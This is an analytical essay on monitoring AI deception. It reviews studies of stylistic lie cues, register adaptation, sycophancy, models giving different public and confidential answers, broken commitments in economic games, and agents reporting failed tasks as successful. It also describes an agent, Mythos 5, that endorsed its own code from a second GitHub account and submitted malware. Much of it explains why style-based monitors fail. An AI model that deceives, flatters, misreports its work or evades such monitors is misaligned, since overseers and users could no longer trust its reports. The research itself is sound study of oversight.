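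One reply draws on interpersonal deception theory. If liars adjust to their listeners, their wording should differ between a live chat and an essay for an unknown reader. Hauch and colleagues found that the kind of event, the liar's motivation and the intensity of the interaction all changed the size of the effects. A monitor could therefore learn the cues separately for each setting, but this would require known lies from every setting, written by similar writers, and few operators have such a collection. The theory also has to predict the direction of a cue in advance, or any reversal will seem to confirm it.

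### Detecting a disguised style

Afroz, Brennan and Greenstadt (2012), in *Detecting Hoaxes, Frauds, and Deception in Writing Style Online*, tried to detect whether a writer was hiding their usual style, not whether the text was false. Sixty-eight writers supplied samples of their ordinary business or academic writing. Each then described their neighbourhood while trying to disguise their style, and described a day in their life while imitating the novelist Cormac McCarthy. A classifier with 707 features distinguished the ordinary, disguised and imitative texts with an overall score of 96.6 percent.

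That score (an F-measure, which reflects both misses and false alarms) depends mostly on the ordinary texts. The score was 89.5 percent for disguised texts and 85 percent for imitative ones. A much simpler classifier reached 89 percent overall, although it missed more than half of the texts in each of those two groups.

Afroz and colleagues write that "stylistic deception is not lying". Their classifier should flag an employee who disguises her style to report a real fraud, but not a fraudster who lies in his usual style. Lying and stylistic deception may still leave some of the same traces, since features designed to catch lies also identified imitations fairly well (75.3 percent), though not disguises (59.9 percent). For AI agents, this kind of detector is most relevant to false identities, such as the second GitHub account that Mythos 5 used to endorse its own code. It would have to work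 differently, though, because the human writers in the study were suppressing lifelong habits for an hour at most, and whether a model has comparable habits is a separate question.

The method also worked poorly on practised writers. After training on the McCarthy imitations, the classifier detected only 57 percent of winning entries from contests to imitate Hemingway and Faulkner. It flagged just 14 percent of posts from "A Gay Girl in Damascus", a blog that an American man wrote while posing as a Syrian woman. Afroz and colleagues regard that rate as no better than random error. They think a long hoax gives its author time to edit until the writing looks natural.

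Afroz and colleagues also considered whether the classifier had partly learned the writing assignment instead of the disguise. They answered that it did just as well without topic words, and that its most useful features were mostly function words. But function words vary with register as well as with the writer, so this doesn't rule out an effect of the assignment. The words "she", "he", "beneath" and "beside" were among the most typical of the imitations. A third-person story about someone's day needs such words far more than a business report does, and the researchers accept that the instructions probably explain the extra pronouns. An honest writer who switched from reports to stories would have produced some of the same signals.

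### Tests on text by language models

Milkowski and Weninger had copies of Meta's Llama 3.2 language model play 1,100 text-based games of *Among Us*. Most players are crewmates, who complete tasks on a map. The others are impostors, who secretly kill crewmates and must avoid suspicion. When someone finds a body, the survivors meet and vote on whom to eject. The game is useful for testing the view because an impostor's goal gives it a reason to deceive without a script of lies to follow.

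Impostors and crewmates sounded almost identical. Google's Gemini sorted nearly 35,000 messages by function and labelled 99.3 percent of crewmates' messages and 98.1 percent of impostors' as directives, such as a proposal to check a room. Impostors stated or denied facts more often, in 1.7 percent of messages against 0.5 percent for crewmates. The difference is statistically reliable but of little practical use, because a monitor that flagged all such messages would still miss more than 98 percent of what impostors wrote.

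Gemini also labelled deceptive strategies, of which 91 percent were equivocation and 2 percent outright falsehood. A typical equivocation was "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened." Equivocation didn't help impostors win. It was more frequent in games with more ejections, which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to suspicion, in line with interpersonal deception theory. The correlation may instead arise because every ejection requires a meeting, and games with more meetings contain more talk of every kind.

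Equivocation was also the most common label for crewmates. An honest player who saw nothing also has to be vague, so the label probably captures vagueness as much as deceit. The study tested only one model, much weaker than today's, so its results can't show how other models would behave.

*Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covered more models, analysing 5,404 public statements from 150 Chinese-language games of Werewolf played by 12 models. Wolves know one another and kill villagers at night, and by day everyone argues about whom to vote out. Some players on each side have special roles, such as the seer, who learns one player's allegiance each night and reports it. Cui and colleagues compared only ordinary wolves with ordinary villagers to avoid picking up the language of such reports.

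Wolves used slightly more words expressing certainty and slightly more expressing uncertainty. The difference in certainty was one extra dictionary match in about 1,350 words, far more than fit in a single speech, which the platform capped at 240 characters. Wolves also scored higher on emotional intensity, but nearly all of this came from the word *tai* ("too"), which the dictionary counted as emotional. Wolves were using it to question other players' stories, as in "too much of a coincidence". With *tai* removed from the dictionary, the difference fell from 0.139 matches per 100 words to 0.002.

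Human readers found clearer differences. Three people who did not know the roles rated 392 statements on scales from 0 to 3. After adjustment for length and model, wolves scored 0.42 higher for over-explaining in their own defence and 0.32 higher for presenting themselves as fair or reliable. They scored no higher for making confident claims on thin evidence. These results give some support to a version of the view in which the monitor judges the purpose of a passage and does not merely count words.

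The largest difference in model text comes from *RogueAI* (2026), which describes a game for visitors to an Italian science festival. Each player questioned two agents about a scenario such as an e-mail breach, then chose which one to shut off. Both agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, but one had instructions to answer truthfully and the other to deceive. In 415 completed games, players identified the deceiver 56.6 percent of the time. Accusing an agent directly did not help, as players who did so were right only 50.6 percent of the time.

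The deceptive agent hedged in 30 percent of its answers, against 17 percent for the truthful one, and asked the player a question three times as often. Its answers were also slightly shorter. A simple classifier using these features and the number of ellipses picked the deceiver in 75.6 percent of games. Even the rule "choose the agent that wrote less" was right in 60.8 percent of games, more often than the players were.

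This is the best evidence in the group that style can hold information that readers overlook, but the test conditions were favourable. The classifier compared the deceiver with an honest twin answering about the same scenario, and it was trained and tested on the same three scenarios. A monitor usually has only one agent to examine and no twin for comparison. The deceptive agent had also been told to deceive, so its evasions may show how GPT-4.1 plays a liar, which might differ from how a model writes when it deceives to finish a task. The cues also differ from those of human liars. People who lied were no more uncertain than truth-tellers in the pooled software studies, and in the chat study they wrote more rather than less.

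### Topic, role or deceit

A classifier can score well without learning anything about deception if the honest and deceptive texts differ in some other way. The most reused data in the field are hotel reviews. Loconte and colleagues point out that the genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor and the fake ones from paid online workers, so a classifier may simply be separating two groups of writers. *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025) takes its title from a similar problem in reviews of Chicago hotels, where the city's name was itself a sign of a fake. That might reflect how people write about a place they haven't visited, but the word is unlikely to help detect fake reviews of hotels in other cities.

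In *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings*, Gröndahl and Asokan (2019) conducted a large literature review and concluded that deception itself leaves no stylistic trace independent of content. They accepted that particular cues work in particular collections of text, but found that these cues fail when the subject changes.

In games, the problem is the player's role rather than the topic. Cui and colleagues trained a classifier that separated the wolf side from ordinary villagers with 88.1 percent accuracy. The same method separated villagers with special roles, such as the seer, from ordinary villagers with 89.8 percent accuracy. A seer reporting an inspection is on the honest side but is just as easy to pick out as a wolf, so the high accuracy shows that players with different roles talk differently.

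In a further experiment, Cui and colleagues came close to changing only the reason to deceive. They took 200 moments from real games and had six models write the next speech three times, always after the same public discussion. The model was a villager speaking normally, a wolf told to speak like a villager, or a wolf told to avoid suspicion. Both wolf versions contained more words of certainty than the villager version. For the wolf imitating a villager, the increase was 0.164 matches per 100 words, about twice the difference in the real games. Emotional intensity also rose, but again only because of *tai*.

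So a change of assigned identity and goal can alter a model's wording even when the model and the conversation stay the same. This supports the view and answers the objection about topic. We can't tell whether deceit caused the change, because the wolf's instructions differed from the villager's in more than one way and nobody checked which speeches were false. The effect is also small, which makes it hard to use on single messages. A monitor could combine evidence from many messages by one agent, but only if the agent deceives often enough for a pattern to build up.

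A stricter test would include honest agents with a reason to be evasive. If the pump company's agent does not yet know why the delivery was late, it may hedge, write briefly and ask the customer for her order number, which would make it look like the deceiver on the *RogueAI* measures.

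## The view that adapting to a reader is ordinary skill

On the opposing view, a monitor can learn something about the reader from a change of register, but nothing about the agent's honesty. Suppose a model reports the same test result to a surgeon and to a ten-year-old patient. The surgeon will understand from "The biopsy was negative" that there is no cancer, but the child may take "negative" to mean bad news. The child would understand the result from "We checked the lump and it isn't dangerous." A model that wrote identically to both would be a worse writer and no more honest, and it might leave the child believing something false.

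### Why models adapt

Users often ask an agent to write at a level that suits them. In *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, Panigrahi and August (2026) had 16 people, most from research or technical backgrounds, explore unfamiliar scientific topics with two chat interfaces. One interface had a slider for the complexity of each answer, and 13 of the 16 liked the control it gave them. Seven people described the level they wanted in their own prompts, four of them before they had seen the slider. A monitor that treated every such adjustment as suspicious would flag agents for following users' instructions.

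Supporters also say that training rewards adaptation, which is only partly right. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) had 16 versions of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models take over one speaker's part in existing dialogues, then compared the models' lines with the human lines they replaced. For length and function words, they scored how well a reply matched the previous turn as 1 − |a − b|/(a + b), where a and b are the values for the two turns. A 10-word reply to a 10-word message scores 1 on length, and a 30-word reply scores 0.5. The models usually matched their partner better than a randomly chosen line did, and in 62.5 percent of comparisons they matched the partner's length significantly better than the original human speaker had.

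But the versions trained to follow instructions generally matched their partners less than the versions trained only to predict text. Much of the matching therefore seems to come from prediction, since each turn in a conversation tends to resemble the one before. This weakens the claim about rewards but supports the broader view that adapting to a reader is ordinary skill, because a model can evidently adapt to a partner before anyone trains it to please users.

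Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, found part of the mechanism for adapting to a reader in three small open models. They averaged each model's internal activations over sentences from an imagined expert, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and subtracted the average over sentences from a novice. The result was a direction that seemed to represent the user's expertise. Pushing the activations in that direction made the models answer career questions in more complex language, and pushing them the other way made the answers simpler. Mentioning a relevant profession in the prompt also moved the activations towards "expert".

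A register shift can come from something like an estimate of what the reader knows. That estimate may be unfair. Users who reported high incomes got answers at a different reading level from users who reported low ones, although income doesn't indicate expertise. This fault is worth fixing, but it doesn't deceive users about the answer's content.

### How linguists measure a register

The linguist Douglas Biber introduced multidimensional analysis in 1988 to compare registers by many features at once. A program first counts how often each of 67 features appears in each text. The features include past-tense verbs, third-person pronouns and nominalisations (nouns like "delivery" that come from verbs or adjectives).

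The next step is to group the features that occur together. Stories have many past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns because they recount what other people did, while contracts have few of either. A statistical method called factor analysis finds such groups across a large collection of texts. Biber found six in a collection covering 23 registers and named each after the function its features seem to share. He called the group in this example narrative versus non-narrative. Another runs from involved language, such as conversation, to informational language, such as an academic article. The other four concern how much readers need to know about the situation to understand a text, how openly persuasive it is, how abstract it is, and how much it seems composed on the spot.

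The last step is to score each text on these dimensions. In the simplest version, the analyst rescales every count so that 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above average, then adds up the rescaled counts in a group, subtracting those for features at the opposite end of the dimension. A text with past-tense verbs 2 standard deviations above average, third-person pronouns 1 above and everything else average would score 3 for narrative.

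The scores are easier to interpret than separate word counts. In the pump example, the message to the customer has more "I" and "you" than the one to the auditor, which might look odd on its own. On Biber's first dimension, the message to the customer scores as more involved, as an apology should.

### How well models vary their register

Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, applied this analysis to 16 models. They gave each model the first 500 words of texts from a varied collection of British English, asked it to continue in the same style, and compared the result with the human author's own continuation. Human authors' style also shifts as a text goes on, so the benchmark measures each model's error relative to the variation between the two parts of the human texts.

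The best model in English was the base version of Llama 3.1, which has no instruction training. Its text was about as close to the human continuation as the two human parts were to each other. Most models did worse and made similar errors. Their writing was more informational, and they spelled out references that a human would have left to the situation. They had little trouble with narrative. Instruction-tuned models often did worse than base models. In Czech, the best model was about as far off as the worst ones in English.

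Milička and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 Turbo once with a short instruction to continue the text and once with the long system prompt that OpenAI had used for ChatGPT. With the long prompt, the model's style was closer to that of the GPT-4 models than to its own style with the short one. Neither prompt gave the model anything to lie about. A monitor that treats style shifts as evidence of deception could therefore flag an agent because a company had rewritten its instructions.

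Continuing a text is a fairly easy test, because the model has 500 words of the right style to copy. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) instead described the situation and left the models to work out the register. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* reports their tests of seven open models on conversation, academic introductions, how-to articles, short stories and news. They measured the distance between human and model texts on Biber's 67 features using maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that compares the underlying distributions of two sets of texts and is zero only if those distributions are identical.

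Two samples of 600 human texts were rarely more than 0.0025 apart on the squared version of this measure. Every model was further than that from the human texts in every register, and conversation was especially hard to match. The ranking of the models also changed with the register. Alibaba's Qwen models came closest to human conversation, stories and news, while Apertus, a fully open model, came closest in academic writing and how-to articles. Showing the models up to three human examples made little difference overall. Some habits, such as a preference for longer words, appeared in every register.

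These results suggest that models have a range of registers, but that their writing keeps traits that distinguish it from human writing. A monitor that compared an agent with human writers would mostly detect those traits, and would flag honest agents for them. It would do better to compare an agent's apology with other apologies the same agent wrote under the same instructions.

Models also adjust imprecisely to small differences between readers. Panigrahi and August had several models answer 98 scientific questions for five audiences, from a college student to a senior researcher. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning did best on jargon, using more of it at every step up for 46 percent of the questions. Random ordering would produce this pattern for only one question in 120, so the model showed real but unreliable skill. All the models handled the first step well, from college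 student to junior PhD student. At the last step, from postdoctoral researcher to senior researcher, GPT-5.1 increased the jargon for only 28 percent of the questions.

GPT-4, an older model, had similar trouble with readers who differed more widely. In *ELI-Why*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) asked people to guess whether its explanations were meant for readers with an elementary-school, high-school or graduate-level education. People guessed correctly about half the time, compared with 79 percent for explanations the researchers had picked from the web. So a message that suits its reader badly may be clumsy rather than deceptive. None of these tests included the leading models of late 2026, which may well be better at adapting to readers.

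### Writing for an observer

The observation experiment by Covas and Hidalgo Toledo is useful here because the agents had no reason to deceive anyone. The researchers used each of the five notices about who was observing in 20 debates, with four copies of the model arguing for ten rounds in each. They measured the percentage change in the type-token ratio (distinct words divided by total words) from the first round to the last, so a rise from 0.40 to 0.50 would count as 25 percent.

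| What the notice told the agents | Rise in type-token ratio | Average message length (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| University researchers are recording and evaluating you | 24.9% | 1,205 |
| You are being recorded and evaluated (no institution named) | 24.2% | 1,208 |
| An automated AI auditor is recording and evaluating you | 22.2% | 1,201 |
| Nobody is observing you | 20.6% | 1,198 |
| University researchers are your audience but are not monitoring you | 17.7% | 1,239 |

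The notice made some difference to vocabulary in an overall test (p = 0.031). Only the notices in the top and bottom rows differed significantly from each other. That difference was large (d = 1.05) but only just remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons (p = 0.034). The ratio rose by at least 17.7 percent under every notice, whoever was supposed to be watching, so most of the rise came as the debate progressed.

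A known weakness of the measure is that longer texts repeat more of their words, which lowers the ratio. The messages written under the notice with the smallest rise in vocabulary were also the longest. They were only about 3 percent longer, which probably can't explain the whole gap, but a measure that corrects for length would have been safer. The ratio is also a poor guide to register, because both chatty and formal writing can have a varied vocabulary. Biber's dimensions would have shown which way the agents' language moved.

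The evidence of replication is hard to accept as it stands. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo report two independent runs of four of the notices, with 20 debates per notice in each run. For three notices, the averages of the two runs are identical to one decimal place, but individual debates varied so much that two such averages should typically differ by a percentage point or two by chance. The debate counts are also inconsistent, because two runs of four notices plus one run of the fifth would make 180 debates, and they report 100.

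The paper also seems to describe the notice about an AI auditor inconsistently. The method description says the notice kept the monitoring but replaced the human observers with a machine, while an earlier passage describes what seems to be the same condition as a private setting. The result for the AI auditor condition did not differ significantly from any of the others, so it can't support the paper's claim that models respond more strongly to human evaluators than to automated ones.

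Covas and Hidalgo Toledo interpret the pattern as "functional strategic action". The term adapts the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's distinction between communicative action, which aims at mutual understanding, and strategic action, which aims at success. "Functional" means they are describing behaviour, not intentions. Even so, the claim is too strong, because no outcome depended on impressing the observers, and nothing in the design showed that varied vocabulary would impress them. Bell's audience design explains the results at least as well. A test of strategy would have to keep the audience fixed and change what the agent stood to gain.

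Even a strategic choice of words need not deceive anyone, as with the assistant in the Cardiff travel agency. Suppose the pump company tells its agent to encourage customers to take credit instead of refunds. The agent writes to a busy customer, "We owe you a refund. If you'd prefer credit, it's worth 10 percent more and you can use it today." It sends an accountant the same offer as two lines of figures. The agent adapts its register to achieve a goal, but if the offer is true and the right to a refund is clear, neither customer comes to believe anything false.

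Persuasion of this kind becomes deceptive if the agent hides something important, for example by presenting the company's preference as neutral advice. One possible check is to tell the agent that evaluators are reading and see whether it argues less forcefully. If it does, it may have been concealing its aim, or it may just write more cautiously for evaluators. If it argues just as forcefully, it is at least not limiting the persuasion to times when it thinks it is unobserved.

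### Writing to superiors and subordinates

An agent's rank also changes how it writes, though less consistently than the news coverage suggested. Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* reported that lower-ranking agents were more likely to match their partner's language, easier to persuade and more willing to follow unsafe requests. The article was based on *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi, 2026), which gave six models paired roles, such as school principal and teacher, and had them talk for up to 15 turns.

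The clearest effect was on pronouns. Among people, leaders tend to say "we" more and "I" less than those they lead. GPT-5 followed this pattern. "I", "me" and "my" made up 1.15 percent of its words in the junior role and 0.77 percent in the senior one. The effect was also clear in GPT-4.1 but absent in two of the smaller models.

In the student experiments by Newman and colleagues, liars on average used fewer first-person singular pronouns. GPT-5 used a third fewer when it was only playing the boss, so a lie detector that relies on this cue could mistake a change of role for deception.

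The evidence does not support the finding about matching language. Vijjini and colleagues first measured how often speakers in each role used eight types of function word when talking to others in the same role. They then counted for how many of the eight types a speaker moved closer to the other role's usual rate than to their own role's. Junior speakers scored slightly higher than senior ones, but the differences were not statistically significant. Both GPT models scored about four out of eight, roughly what chance would produce.

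The effects on persuasion and compliance went in the reported direction in all six models, but they were small. GPT-5 persuaded its partner in 18.2 percent of conversations when it had the senior role and 15.7 percent when it had the junior one. Agents playing GPT-5's juniors complied with 7.4 percent of unsafe requests from their senior, compared with 5.2 percent compliance when the request came from a junior. Some "unsafe" requests were as mild as asking for a dirty joke. Another model judged the outcomes, and human checkers agreed with it only about four times out of five, so gaps of two or three points need some caution.

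Barkett (2026) found a much larger effect in a simpler experiment, reported in *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*. He had two copies of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, rate the sentiment of film reviews. He labelled one a senior expert and the other a junior trainee, showed each the other's rating and let both revise. The junior moved towards its partner's rating in 59 percent of trials and the senior in 24 percent, although the labels did not indicate which rating was right. When he paired GPT-4.1 nano with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo and labelled the weaker model senior, this gap disappeared and both deferred about three quarters of the time.

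Deference like this changes the rating itself, not just the wording. It still isn't clearly deception, because the junior agent may have treated its partner's title as evidence, as a human trainee would, and the study didn't collect a private answer to compare with the public one. But a company that used two agents to check each other's work would get a weaker check than it expected, and it couldn't tell this from the junior agent's polite, suitably deferential wording.

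### Why skilled adaptation is not a sign of honesty

Critics can accept nearly all of this and still object that a skill can serve any purpose. The pump agent that falsely blames the snow can apologize as warmly as the honest one. Mythos 5 submitted its malware to GitHub in the modest tone of a volunteer who had fixed a crash. A fraudster needs to sound normal more than an honest person does, so a monitor should not clear an agent just because its register suits the reader.

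Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes the point exact:

odds of deception after seeing the shift = odds before × P(shift | deceptive) / P(shift | honest)

The two probabilities are how often deceptive and honest messages show the shift. If they are equal, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same. For example, if one message in 100 is deceptive, one in 100 of the messages with a shift will be deceptive too. The shift would count in the agent's favour only if honest messages showed it more often than deceptive ones. None of the experiments on register, observation or rank compared honest messages with deceptive ones, so they can't show that honest messages do, or that the two rates are exactly equal.

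Some stylistic features are more common in deceptive answers than in truthful ones, at least in favourable conditions. In the science-festival game with two agents, the deceiver hedged in 30 percent of its answers and its truthful twin in 17 percent, a ratio of about 1.8. If one answer in 100 were deceptive, a hedge would raise the probability of deception to about 1.7 in 100. The claim that style alone provides no evidence of deception is therefore slightly too strong, but a monitor that acted on one hedge would be wrong about 98 times out of 100.

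The view also assumes that how an agent writes is separate from what it decides, but the two can have a common cause. Fuentes and Mueller applied the direction that had made answers simpler or more complex to models screening job applicants. The smallest model normally recommended hiring about 50 percent of them. With the same résumés, it recommended 75 percent when pushed towards "expert" and 25 percent when pushed towards "novice". An agent that starts writing more simply to someone may therefore also be judging them differently. This need not involve deceit, but a monitor that dismissed the simpler wording as ordinary adaptation to the reader would miss the change in judgment.

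## The view that monitors should compare claims across audiences

A monitor can also ignore tone and compare what the agent tells different readers. On this view, an agent may change its tone for each reader, but its facts, judgements and commitments should stay the same. If the pump company's agent gives the customer and the engineer conflicting reasons for the delay, the monitor can tell without outside evidence that at least one of them has false information. A judgement changes if the agent tells the buyer that a pump is powerful enough but tells the workshop that it is too weak. A commitment changes if the agent promises the customer delivery on Thursday but books the van for Friday.

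A contradiction doesn't show which claim is false or why the agent made it. The agent may have learned the real cause only after it wrote to the customer. It may also have a good reason to tell one reader less, and "I can't discuss that" doesn't contradict a fuller answer to someone else. The method works best against lies tailored to the reader and can miss an agent that tells everyone the same lie. Mythos 5 insisted to everyone in the GitHub discussion that its code was harmless, so comparing those comments with one another would have revealed no contradiction.

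### The basic test

To compare claims across audiences, a tester gives the agent the same records and the same question several times, changing only the description of the reader, who might be a customer in one run and an auditor in another. The tester then lists the claims in each answer, ignoring greetings and tone, and looks for claims that can't both be true.

Language models can also give different answers to the same reader, so the test needs a baseline. Suppose the claims conflict in 12 of 100 pairs of answers to different readers, and in 9 of 100 pairs to the same reader. Then the change of reader accounts for only about 3 of the 12 conflicts. The rest may come from chance or from drift in the persona the model is playing.

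*ConsistencyAI* (2025) applies a version of this test, asking models for facts on a topic on behalf of different personas and measuring how well the answers agree. It doesn't check whether the facts are true. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) reports that Llama 3 and Qwen3 were less likely to advise older users to see a doctor about the same symptoms, and recommended lower starting salaries for older users with the same qualifications. The test found a harmful bias but not deception, since nothing suggests that either model had a goal that this advice served.

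### Sycophancy

Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, is the best-studied case of claims that change with the reader. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five AI assistants. They asked for comments on an argument, a poem or a mathematical solution, and sometimes said they really liked or really disliked it. Feedback on the same text was more positive when they said they liked it and more negative when they said they disliked it. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98 percent of questions.

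Sharma and colleagues traced part of the problem to training on human approval, in which people choose the better of two answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the assistant learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. The researchers had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers for 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and calculated how well each feature predicted people's choices. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors, though no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. People also favored truthful answers, so the training encouraged both agreement and truthfulness.

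In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. The company later attributed this behavior partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Newer evidence suggests that approval is not the main source of sycophancy in every model. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three small models whose developers had released the intermediate versions. The base model only predicts text. Instruction training then teaches it from example answers, and preference training teaches it which of two answers people favour. The averages below, calculated from the paper's results, are percentages of sycophantic responses.

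| Kind of sycophancy | Base model | After instruction training | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer under pressure | 68 | 55 | 52 | 52 |
| Agreeing with the user's opinions | 72 | 85 | 89 | 93 |
| Protecting the user's self-image | 47 | 78 | 79 | 78 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Most of the increase in flattery and agreement came earlier, from the example answers. Human approval may still have contributed, because people choose those examples, and some may come from models that had already learned to please. The three models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the results don't contradict OpenAI's account of GPT-4o.

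#### Tone and content

Sycophancy can affect an answer's tone, its content or both. If a user says that 18 − 12 is 5, a model might flatter the user while correcting the error ("Brilliant question, but it's 6") or agree without any praise ("Yes, 5"). Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, found that models represent praise and false agreement separately. As Fuentes and Mueller did for expertise, they found a direction in a model's internal activations for each. Pushing the activations along one direction increased that behaviour but hardly changed the other. A developer could therefore remove the compliments and leave the false agreement in place.

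Tone and content are harder to separate outside arithmetic. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) reports that most sycophantic praise exaggerates the quality of the user's work. "What a thoughtful question" is probably just tone, but "Your business plan is excellent" is a judgement, and the agent might give an investor a different one. A monitor that deletes all compliments before comparing answers would miss that difference.

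#### Misleading without a plan

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested whether sycophantic models seek their user's approval, as a human flatterer does. They took multiple-choice questions that two OpenAI models and two Anthropic models could answer correctly, and added a sentence supporting a wrong option. The models adopted the wrong answer more often when the sentence cited a credible source, such as a textbook, than when it stated the user's opinion.

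The researchers then varied who would see the answer. In one version the user would see it and could respond, and in the other only a private grader would see it. The user's mistake had about the same influence in both. The researchers also checked that the models could use this information, with a separate task in which the best choice depended on whether the user would receive the reply.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that the models treat what a user says as evidence and give it too much weight. If so, a sycophantic answer can leave the user with a false belief even if the model didn't intend to mislead them. The conclusion may not extend to flattery, because the questions had factual answers and the models were told that only correctness counted.

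This result complicates the basic test, because a reader who states an opinion changes the information the agent has as well as its audience. Comparing what the user sees with what a private grader sees would miss this kind of sycophancy, since the error appears in both. The tester also needs a version of the question without the user's opinion.

A monitor should not treat every change of answer as a fault. Anthropic's Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion in 21 percent of cases, compared with 78 percent for its Sonnet 5. This was partly because Opus 5 was less likely to follow suggestions in general. When a source described as reliable made the suggestion, Opus 5 followed it only 27 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for Sonnet 5, and half of these suggestions were correct. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) similarly found that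 instructions against sycophancy prevented some errors but sometimes turned correct answers into uncertain ones.

Users are badly placed to notice the problem because each sees only the answer that suits them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) also cites research in which people trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased. A monitor can compare the answers given to different users.

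### Public and off-the-record answers

The audience mattered much more when models had to make a judgement with social consequences. Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, had pairs of agents discuss a promotion, the endorsement of a bill or the submission of a manuscript. At each turn, an agent gave one answer that its partner would see and another that it was told was confidential. Both answers included a yes-or-no position on the decision, but only the public one became part of the later conversation.

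In some runs, the researchers gave one agent a reason to agree with its partner, such as owing the partner a favour or depending on them for future funding, but never told it to agree. Across ten models, that agent's public and confidential positions differed in 39.9 percent of turns, compared with 2.8 percent when the prompt added no such background. The positions differed in 0.5 percent of turns when the background supported the agent's own position, so extra context alone doesn't explain the effect.

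Few of the models were close to the 39.9 percent average. Four (GLM-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4) averaged about 75 percent under pressure, while the other six averaged about 16 percent. Individual results ranged from zero for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, under pressure about the future, to 92 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, under pressure about the past. The public and confidential explanations conflicted less often than the positions they accompanied. With the stated positions removed, an automated comparison classified the two texts as contradictory in 19.4 percent of cases under pressure.

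#### Is the private answer the sincere one?

Some of the confidential answers read like confessions. In the promotion scenario, one agent wrote that it had "publicly aligned with the committee to maintain momentum and honor my sponsor's influence" and that the evidence for the promotion was still insufficient.

But a confidential answer also has an audience, and a prompt that promises secrecy may just lead the model to write in a candid register. Fiction and office gossip are full of junior colleagues who agree in the meeting and complain afterwards, and a model could be continuing that pattern even though it has no career to protect. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues say explicitly that they don't treat the confidential answers as revealing what a model believes.

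There is still reason to think the pressure changed the public answer rather than the confidential one. The two answers nearly always matched without pressure, but under pressure the public one often moved towards the partner's position while the confidential one still included the agent's original concerns. A manager who relied on the public recommendation would not know that it depended on who was listening, and that matters whether or not the model holds a sincere view.

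Investigators could learn more by giving the agent a secret vote that decides the promotion. If it voted the way it had answered in confidence, the confidential answer would at least be the better guide to its actions. But a private answer might still not predict behaviour elsewhere. Mythos 5, for example, said that attacking the GitHub maintainers would be harmful and attacked them anyway.

### Comparing what agents say with what they do

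Researchers can use games to compare an agent's private plan and public announcement with its action. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play six economic games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, including what it intended to do and what it would announce. It then made its announcement, saw the others' and acted. An agent broke its commitment if its action differed from its announcement. Shi and colleagues called the break premeditated if the announcement had also differed from the plan.

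How often a model broke its word depended heavily on the game. In groups of five agents all using the same model, Claude Opus 4.6 never broke its word in a game that rewards everyone according to the lowest effort in the group, but did so 61.9 percent of the time in a game where one player must accept a loss to save the rest. Llama 4 Maverick's rate ranged from 10.2 to 98.6 percent. A monitor therefore can't measure a model's honesty in one setting and assume the result holds in another.

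In the games with the most broken commitments, over 90 percent of the breaks were premeditated. This may be weaker evidence of planned deception than it seems, because the plan is also text that the model wrote for a prompt. Asking separately for the intended action and the planned announcement may have suggested that the two could differ. In the game about paying to save the group, however, only 4.5 percent of GPT-5.2's breaks were premeditated, so it mostly changed course after hearing the others.

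A broken promise also has to be believed to deceive anyone. In one game, five diners split a restaurant bill, so each is tempted to order an expensive meal, although all would be better off ordering cheap ones. GPT-5.2 agents broke their announcements 96.7 percent of the time, but they rated their trust in one another at only 1.0 to 1.2 out of 5, so the announcements probably fooled nobody. Llama agents broke theirs 98.4 percent of the time in the opposite direction, announcing expensive meals and ordering cheap ones, and everyone earned more as a result. Deception is a greater danger in mixed groups, where some models treated announcements as binding and others did not. Shi and colleagues found payoff gaps of up to 5 points in these groups, which lasted all ten rounds.

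#### Failures hidden from users

An agent's report to its user can also contradict the record of its work. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested agents built on 11 models with 200 ordinary tasks that the agents could not complete as instructed, for example because the file-reading tool was broken. They counted a case as upward deception when the agent's final report presented the task as successful but the record of its actions showed a failure. This definition requires no judgement about intent.

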